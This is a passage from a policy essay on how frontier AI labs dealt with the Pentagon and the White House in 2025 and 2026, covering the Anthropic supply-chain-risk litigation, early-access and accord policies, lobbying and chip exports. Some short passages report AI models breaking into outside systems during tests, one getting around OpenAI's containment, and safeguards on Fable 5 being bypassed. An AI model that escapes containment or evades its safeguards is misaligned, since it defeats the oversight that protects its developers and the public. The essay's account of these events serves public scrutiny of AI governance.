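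| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District Judge Rita Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's directive and one designation | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
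| Reason the court found for the Pentagon's action | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Lin, a Biden appointee, wrote that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and that they had no basis to believe it would sabotage its model. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the ruling and reports that the government was expected to fight it. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government broke the law by using powers outside the disputed contract to punish Anthropic for refusing the government's terms and criticizing it.

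The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. That language easily covers a hidden back door, but much less clearly covers a company that openly tells its customer what the product will not do. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, held that it could cover such a company. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that the model might not perform as needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

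The act also requires officials to show that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could have declined to do business with the company, while the government's lawyer said it had to act quickly. The government's continued use of Claude for months afterward weakens its claim of urgency, though a large organization cannot replace such a system immediately.

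On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intentions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, argues that the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. Anthropic therefore entered December shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protected its business with other agencies.

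### The deals with rival labs

Even before the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's models to refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A related document carries signatures from 6 February, three weeks before Trump's order. OpenAI says that the wording came from a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected it, which would still mean that the Pentagon asked for the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

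OpenAI says its agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These sound like the limits the Pentagon had just refused when Anthropic asked for them. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's limits follow existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed".

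On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX. DW noted that Anthropic was not among them. Oracle soon became the eighth. The announced terms allow "lawful operational use", close to the wording Anthropic had rejected. One company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying, and the Miami Herald reported that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts.

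Employees objected again, with less success than in 2018. After the dispute with Anthropic began, nearly 1,000 people at Google and about 100 at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses. In the week of the May agreements, hundreds of Google employees urged the company to turn down all classified work, arguing that they would have no way to learn about harmful uses. Google signed anyway. It could leave Maven in 2018 with few consequences, but by 2026 its closest competitors were all accepting military work.

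### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that turned the lesson officials had drawn from the dispute into general policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that the military depends on. They must also bring in advanced models from several suppliers, so that no single lab becomes indispensable. The memorandum replaces one that Biden issued and orders a new directive on autonomous weapons. In it the government also promises never to use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, but this does not address Amodei's objection to legal surveillance.

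The rule on changes has a military justification, since an army cannot risk a supplier switching off its software during a war. But labs update their models often, sometimes to fix dangerous behavior. A lab that discovered such a problem in a military system would now need permission to fix it, and the White House summary mentions no exception for emergencies. Arms makers face similar controls on changes to an approved design, but an aircraft's behavior is usually better understood before it enters service than a new AI model's.

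### Alliance, domination or bargaining

In this dispute the government pressed a supplier to drop a limit, whereas in the usual account of the military-industrial complex, suppliers push the government away from restraint. Hegseth made the demand, and no lab needed the change to sell its models. Anthropic's rivals gained customers, but much of the industry took Anthropic's side. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting the company and one supporting the government. The 15 include briefs from trade associations, OpenAI and Google employees, and former military leaders.

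Up to 26 February the dispute looks like ordinary bargaining. A buyer wanted different terms, the seller refused, and other sellers were available. The penalties that followed were unusual. The Pentagon can usually discipline an arms maker by withholding orders, but it has no such leverage over technology companies. Lauren Dailey, who helped the Pentagon buy from Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. Losing up to $200 million would not have hurt Anthropic much, which may be why the government chose measures that threatened the company's business with other customers.

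If the government was trying to dominate its suppliers, it only partly succeeded. Anthropic kept both prohibitions, won in one court and continued to grow. Seng (2026) argues in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google* that mutual dependence is shifting power from the state to a handful of companies. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude partly supports this view. But by September the department had mostly replaced a supplier it had depended on completely, so it needs frontier labs as a group more than it needs any one of them.

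The best evidence for an alliance is the conduct of the other labs. They share information with the Pentagon, advise it on strategy and, in OpenAI's case, place engineers inside its commands. Their decisions also settled the outcome of the dispute. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept the two limits or do without the best American models. Instead, Anthropic's refusal gave the other labs an opportunity. Even if nobody plans it, such a market can gradually remove suppliers that insist on limits, leaving the government with labs that share its views or don't voice their objections.

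The two limits concerned how the military uses AI, and Anthropic was willing to supply nearly everything else the Pentagon wanted. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about whether labs would accept limits on how powerful their models become. It is better evidence of what a lab risks by setting terms for the government. If the September ruling stands, the defense secretary can exclude a supplier as a security risk because of restrictions the supplier openly builds into its product.

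## How frontier labs and the White House shaped limits on AI in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude. Labs have a stronger reason to resist limits on which models they may train or release, because those limits would affect their whole business. In 2025 and 2026, companies and officials together weakened or delayed several such limits. But the labs often wanted different things, and President Trump rarely needed much persuading.

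### The argument from competition with China

In Washington, opponents of AI rules usually argue that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, that the American lead over China is small, and that rules would slow American labs while China would not slow down in return. They conclude that regulation would give China the lead.

Trump opposed strict limits on AI before the labs argued against them in writing. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required companies to share safety test results with the government. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. The labs sent their advice in March, when the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to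 overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that policy decisions would settle a global competition.

OpenAI also asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return. Anthropic responded differently to the same rivalry, asking for stricter controls on chip exports and more government testing of powerful models.

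The plan appeared in July 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) describes it as centered on beating China and speeding up AI development. The administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, which suited OpenAI. It also planned to test frontier models for national security risks and enforce chip controls more strictly, as Anthropic had wanted. The order of events makes it hard to attribute the policy to the labs' submissions, though technology investors who disliked regulation had backed Trump's 2024 campaign and may have influenced him earlier.

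Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that a country should try to win the AI race, and asks whether deregulation would help. He disputes three assumptions behind the belief that it would. The first is that a lead gained through speed will last; he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules seriously slow innovation; he argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer; he warns that unregulated models would give adversaries tools for propaganda and help small groups make biological weapons, and that a race could end with systems nobody can control.

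His third point is the strongest, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it whether or not that country is ahead. The narrowing gap supports him less than he thinks, because someone who believes that even a brief lead could be decisive will see a small gap as a reason to hurry. His evidence that regulation helps innovation comes largely from environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months.

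The claim that China is close behind is easier to check than the missile gap was. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download and test, whereas in 1958 nobody outside the Soviet government could count its missiles. Threat inflation is more likely in claims about how valuable a short lead would be, because those claims can't be tested.

Abiri thinks the argument persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Commercial interest explains why a company would repeat the argument, but Eric Schmidt's AI commission was making a similar case in 2019, and many officials who make it have no commercial interest in it.

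The argument also failed in Congress on its supporters' largest request. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the White House and much of the industry wanted. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, after child safety groups and many Republican governors opposed it.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order threatening states that passed AI laws he considered burdensome, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But Semafor reported in May 2026 that the White House had given OpenAI permission to keep seeking state regulation. A company that can help write a state's rules may prefer them to uncertainty, especially if other states copy them.

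### Lobbying and election money

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists tracked nine AI companies with recent Pentagon business and found that their spending on defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees also gave about 60 percent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. The rise in lobbying is partly a result of how the Bulletin chose the companies, since those that now sell to the military had little reason to lobby on defense before they started selling to it. The companies still spend much less than the five largest contractors, and their lobbying mostly concerns contracts and purchasing rules.

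Total spending on lobbying, across all subjects, has grown too. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to slightly more than OpenAI's over the same period. Meta, which also lobbies on privacy and children's safety, spent about $26 million in 2025.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes heavy regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up separate funds for state elections. The network around Public First Action supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, although Anthropic says the group may not use Anthropic's $40 million contribution for elections. The Bulletin reports that OpenAI employees are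 backing another fund, the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation than Leading the Future does.

Such funds can influence Congress without winning many races. A legislator who sees millions of dollars spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision won't appear in any voting record. But the money on both sides makes it harder to treat "the AI industry" as one interest. Conviction explains part of this split, since Brockman and his employees work for the same company but fund opposing causes.

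### The June 2026 order on early access

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, because hackers could have used it against hospitals, banks and power systems. White House officials responded with a draft executive order under which labs could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release, so the agencies could find and fix weaknesses first.

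Officials disagreed about how far the plan should go and who should run it. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Earlier in May, Google and Microsoft had agreed to give a Commerce Department testing center early access to their models, but the announcement disappeared from the department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

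Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives beside him, but he called off the signing that day while some of them were still traveling to Washington. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the decision to calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still advised the president. He had apparently told officials a few days earlier that he would not oppose the plan, but then warned Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later president could make it compulsory.

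The evidence against the other two men is weaker. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports denials from Musk and Meta, who both say the conversation with Trump took place after he had decided. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cites its own sources for earlier calls, but one of those sources gives a simpler reason for the delay, that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor adds that the opponents had allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

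Anthropic, OpenAI and much of Trump's own party had supported the voluntary system. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 79 percent favored government testing. The institute had an interest in that result, but it is consistent with other polls showing that most Republicans worry about AI.

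WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with reviving the order in less than two weeks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not wait forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. On 1 June Trump met his advisers, with Sacks joining by phone, and approved a version with a 30-day limit. He signed it the next day.

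Sacks was the main person who asked for the shorter review period. A source told Axios in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that he had secured it, and MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) quotes his public praise for the change. WIRED reported that AI companies had also called 90 days too burdensome, and CNN and The Information reported that some had asked for 14. None of these reports names the companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have supported the program while wanting a shorter review.

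Sacks may also have received credit for adding a clause that was already in the May draft. Axios reports that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for wording that rules out mandatory licensing, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents that wording as part of the new version. But Tech Policy Press compared the texts and found the clause in both. Sacks could have asked for it before May, but Trump did not add it as a concession after canceling the ceremony.

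*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the lab releases it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many accounts wrongly suggest that the 30 days run up to public release. The lab and the government choose the partners together, and if the partners test the model for another month, the public could wait two months. The National Security Agency decides which models the program covers by secretly testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that is dangerous in other ways could fall outside it.

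Sacks argued that 30 days would let labs comply without delaying new models. Labs spend weeks testing a finished model anyway, and a short government review can run at the same time. But his worry about China applies more to delays in research than to delays in release. If American labs are six months ahead and hold back a finished model for 90 days, American users' lead over Chinese users shrinks to three months, but the labs can keep using the model themselves and start training the next one on time. They would lose some sales, which help pay for research, but not three months of progress.

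Without objections from Sacks and the companies, Trump would probably have signed the 90-day version in May. Their objections reduced the government's time with each model by up to two months, though labs could ignore the program in either version. Sacks's position was consistent with his investments, but conviction explains it at least as well. Trump signed a version at all because the public and officials feared cyberattacks. According to WIRED, he agreed once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. A voluntary program needs the industry's consent, but this also let the companies help decide how closely the government could examine them.

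The order was still a step toward restraint. Labs already shared models voluntarily with the Commerce Department's testing center, but Kahn notes that its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the skills to judge advanced cyberattacks. The order gave the National Security Agency and other security agencies a formal role. Until then the White House had also relied on informal pressure. According to press reports Kahn cites, it had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI faced less scrutiny as it expanded access to a model almost as capable. Signing the order also freed Bessent to explore talks with China about a similar framework. A source told WIRED that the talks had been on hold until there was a domestic policy, so Sacks's intervention may have briefly delayed them too.

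### The September 2026 accord

Over the summer Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A lab would monitor its models during training and use, including for biological, chemical and cyber risks. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of them.

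The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
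| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The commitments also remain voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that a company would face no stated consequences for ignoring the accord.

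Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pact's main fault is letting the companies define how much oversight they receive. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the pact's practices. OpenAI already had a mechanism to keep its models off the internet during tests, but the model that broke into Hugging Face got around it.

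Sacks defended the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg said the public needed confidence that the technology worked as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

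Labs can change voluntary controls quickly as models change, while Congress can take years to act. An auditor who sees a lab's internal tests may also learn things that no agency knows. But a lab chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord does not require the auditor to publish anything. In the 1990s Pentagon officials gave false figures even to GAO, which answered to Congress and could bring its complaints to public hearings there. A private auditor who depends on the lab for future work would be easier to mislead and could find it harder to complain.

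Public pressure best explains why the accord exists, since it followed a series of alarming incidents and came five weeks before the midterm elections. The companies' interests better explain its form, which all six could accept because it committed none of them to delay a model or let the government block one. The White House also wanted an accord without those commitments, so the accord is reasonable evidence of an alliance in which each side protects the other from stricter rules. It is not evidence that the companies overruled officials who wanted stricter limits.

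### Labs that asked for limits

Several frontier labs have asked for limits on their own models, which a simple theory of the state-lab alliance would not predict. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down frontier development, and the Bulletin reports that the head of Google DeepMind has argued for a new agency to oversee it.

Anthropic's position reflects both conviction and self-interest. Its founders worried about AI risk before they started the company. But Anthropic also markets itself as the careful lab, and rules that resemble its existing practices might hurt it less than its rivals. It has also continued to compete. According to Basu, its leaked share prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

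The bill Anthropic drafted for Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, is better evidence of the limits the company wanted than its speeches are. The bill would have let the government block a dangerous model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

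A court hearing protects a company from an official who wants to punish it, and Anthropic had good reason to fear such punishment after the way the Pentagon had treated it. But proof that a catastrophe is imminent may come too late to prevent one, especially if most of the evidence is inside the lab. Self-interest probably explains these details better than conviction does, though Anthropic may also have wanted a bill that Republicans could pass.

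OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, though no law required it to. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful behavior. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage because its competitors kept working, so immediate profit cannot explain them, but fear of another incident can. That fear combines concern for the public with concern about lawsuits and new laws. Both pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended.

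On 30 November Brockman and Sam Altman went further and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A model with low perplexity usually gives a high probability to the word that comes next, and it tends to have broader ability.

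Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He shared the company's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but he objected to the measure. Much of a recent model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, which can make it far better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Labs could therefore stay under the limit while their models became more powerful. Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game.

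Both companies could gain from an agreement, because a lab that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, while a shared limit lets every lab slow down without falling behind. Rival governments sign arms treaties for the same reason. A lab could therefore support a limit out of sincere fear, self-interest or both. Skeptics can fairly note that Brockman is also a major donor to the campaign against heavy regulation. An agreement among labs would leave them in charge of the measure, the safeguards and any later change to the limit, and one lab could undo it by refusing. The proposal will be stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI accepts a limit that its next model would exceed.

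### The three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how much they would require before a release. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast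 capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

Public pressure and the summer's incidents explain the bills better than any company's interest does. Sacks had warned Trump in May about an approval requirement like Schiff's, and Anthropic's own draft would have given the government less power to block models. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and the other bills had none. None of the bills had become law, so companies could still claim to have avoided every binding federal limit on frontier models. The record since the 99–1 vote suggests that industry and the White House can delay new restrictions in Congress more easily than they can remove existing state restrictions.

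### Nvidia and chip sales to China

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips because Chinese labs need them to train powerful models. The controls limit a rival's AI but not American labs, so they are part of a policy of dominance rather than restraint. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, campaigned against the controls because they reduced its sales.

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and in July the administration reversed the decision. Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent.

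Huang argued that if Nvidia couldn't sell chips to China, Chinese companies would buy from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and that the United States gains when the world's developers depend on American technology. Sacks made a similar argument from inside the White House. Amodei opposed the sales, saying they would help China catch up. His company, Anthropic, buys chips and competes with Chinese labs, while Nvidia wants to sell to both, so Huang's and Amodei's views of national security matched their companies' interests.

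Profit explains Nvidia's campaign better than conviction or public pressure does, since few voters were asking for more chip sales to China. Profit only partly explains Trump's decisions, because he was also negotiating with China over trade and rare earth metals, which American manufacturers need, and the revenue share gave the government a financial reason to approve exports. Nvidia's campaign probably affected at least the timing, since officials relaxed the H20 rule only three months after tightening it.

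The sales went less smoothly than Nvidia had hoped. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help Huawei, and some buyers obtained chips in other ways. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, but said the company had complied with export controls.

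## How frontier labs differ from arms contractors

Frontier labs need the government's tolerance much more than its money, whereas arms contractors need both. Nvidia is in a similar position to the labs, because it wanted permission from the White House to sell chips abroad and could prosper without any military orders.

### Who depends on whom

The US government accounted for 72 percent of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2025, including 63 percent from the Pentagon, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing for investors. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists total sales of $75.0 billion, so the government's share was about $54 billion.

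The best public figure for OpenAI's Pentagon business is the $200 million ceiling on its 2025 agreement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts the company's annualized revenue, extrapolated from a recent period, at roughly $50 billion.

| | Lockheed Martin | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $75.0 billion (2025) | About $50 billion (November 2026 rate) |
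| Government money | $54 billion | Up to $0.2 billion under the 2025 agreement |
| Share of revenue | 72% | Up to 0.4% |

The comparison is rough. The ceiling could overstate what OpenAI earns from the agreement in a year, because it is a maximum and may cover more than one year. But OpenAI also sells to other agencies, and the Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays for the models on its classified networks. Even ten times the ceiling would be 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Losing the 2025 agreement would cost OpenAI about a day and a half of sales, whereas Lockheed Martin depends on the government for nearly three quarters of its business.

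As a monopsony buyer, the Pentagon can also dictate terms. According to Lockheed Martin's filing, the government can end a contract at its own convenience and sometimes sets the final terms itself after work has begun. It can let competitors use inventions it paid for, and it controls which foreign governments may buy the company's weapons. This power helps explain why the arms industry reorganized after a dinner at the Pentagon in 1993.

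A frontier lab can turn such terms down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had about $131 billion on hand. The Pentagon agreement it lost was worth roughly one day's revenue, so it could afford to refuse Hegseth's demand and wait for a different administration.

Labs' independence from military spending gives them less reason than contractors to campaign for a larger military budget, but it also makes them harder to restrain. The Pentagon shrank the arms industry by buying less. It cannot do that to companies whose customers are hundreds of millions of people and businesses, so limits on labs have to come from law or regulation.

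The government has much more power over labs as a regulator than as a customer. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a risk for investors. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

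### What could make labs more dependent

Labs need enormous computing power, and data centers need land, electricity and permits. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The federal government can offer its own land and speed up permits, so a lab that has promised to pay for computing power it cannot yet use would have good reason to please the officials who make those decisions.

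The government could also gain influence through export permission, as it did with Nvidia. Most large labs want to sell their models worldwide, and a ban on exporting their best models would cost them more than any Pentagon contract pays. Secret work also makes labs dependent on the government, but more slowly. A lab that builds special models and secure facilities for intelligence agencies can't easily sell them to anyone else, and its staff with security clearances become specialists in serving one customer.

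A public stake would give the government an interest in a lab's success. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in June that Trump planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI companies, after the government took stakes in Intel and IBM, though no legal mechanism existed for the plan. A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5 percent of each leading company. At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, more than 200 times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. A safety rule that reduced the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $8.5 billion.

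The last possibility is that the government rescues a lab. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, that its revenue has stopped growing for now, and that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It still has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, so it doesn't need a rescue soon. In 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million in loans to keep Lockheed out of bankruptcy, a plan the Senate approved by one vote. A rescued lab would owe its survival to politicians, who would then be reluctant to let it fail or to pass a law that might bankrupt it.

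### Other differences between the industries

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses without affecting airliners or power stations. AI models are general-purpose products, so a limit on training them would affect hospitals and software companies as well as the army. Labs can therefore find many more allies against a limit than an arms maker can. But general use also gives state legislatures, courts and consumer groups more say over AI than they have over missiles, and these groups helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws. Labs are therefore less likely than arms contractors to capture military policy, but they have more help in resisting limits on their products.

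Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (Frazier, 2024) notes that Google spent more than $100 million to train its Gemini model and that such costs may be growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, a comparable project would cost about $1.4 billion three years later. The small number of companies makes capture easier, because they can agree on a common position quickly, as six did when they signed the September accord. It also makes a limit easier to enforce, because inspectors would have few companies to watch.

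Rivalry works against capture, and it is more political among labs than among contractors. Lockheed Martin says in its filing that companies competing for a contract often end up working on it together, with the loser as a subcontractor. Contractors also all benefit from a larger budget. Labs disagree about regulation, and their executives and employees finance opposing campaigns, so legislators hear experts on both sides. In military work, however, rivalry has weakened restraint, because other labs were ready to replace Anthropic.

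Lockheed Martin employs about 123,000 people, including 72,000 engineers, scientists and information technology specialists. A frontier model depends on a much smaller group of researchers, any of whom a rival would readily hire. Their ability to leave gives them modest influence over whether their employers accept military work, as in the Project Maven protest, but by 2026 it was no longer enough to keep Google out of classified work. Departures can also make a company more willing to accept military contracts, because the people who remain object less.

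Officials rely on the labs to explain the technology, which makes capture more likely. In 1961, the government had its own satellite evidence about Soviet missiles, but with an unreleased AI model, it has only what the lab lets it test. Even after a model is released, officials may depend on companies for warnings. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reports that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, alerted the government to the problem with Fable 5. Amazon also develops its own models, so its warning could be both useful and self-interested.

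The pace of AI development makes it easier for the industry to escape rules, because Congress may still be debating one model when labs release the next. Urgency also discourages officials from waiting for an independent opinion. But the same pace makes any one lab easier to replace. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months, whereas an air force that buys a fighter needs the manufacturer for decades.

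The least familiar difference is that AI can do work that once required many people. Contractors have influence in Congress partly because they employ voters. A data center employs few people once it is built, which removes one source of capture. But many of the checks described in earlier sections came from insiders who objected, such as Roy Woodruff at Livermore and the students who examined Stanford's contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. As fewer people do this work, fewer can notice a problem, refuse an order or tell Congress. An AI system might refuse instead, but the Pentagon has already asked for models that rarely do. This difference could matter more than all the others, and the history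 of the arms industry offers little guidance on it.

### From contracts to state ownership

A state-lab alliance could develop through "soft nationalization", in which the state gains increasing control over private labs through rules, access and contracts while shareholders continue to own them. The Cairo Review expects the government to first learn what labs are building, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring labs into secret military and intelligence work. The government would consider a takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

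| Form | What the government gains | Likely effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
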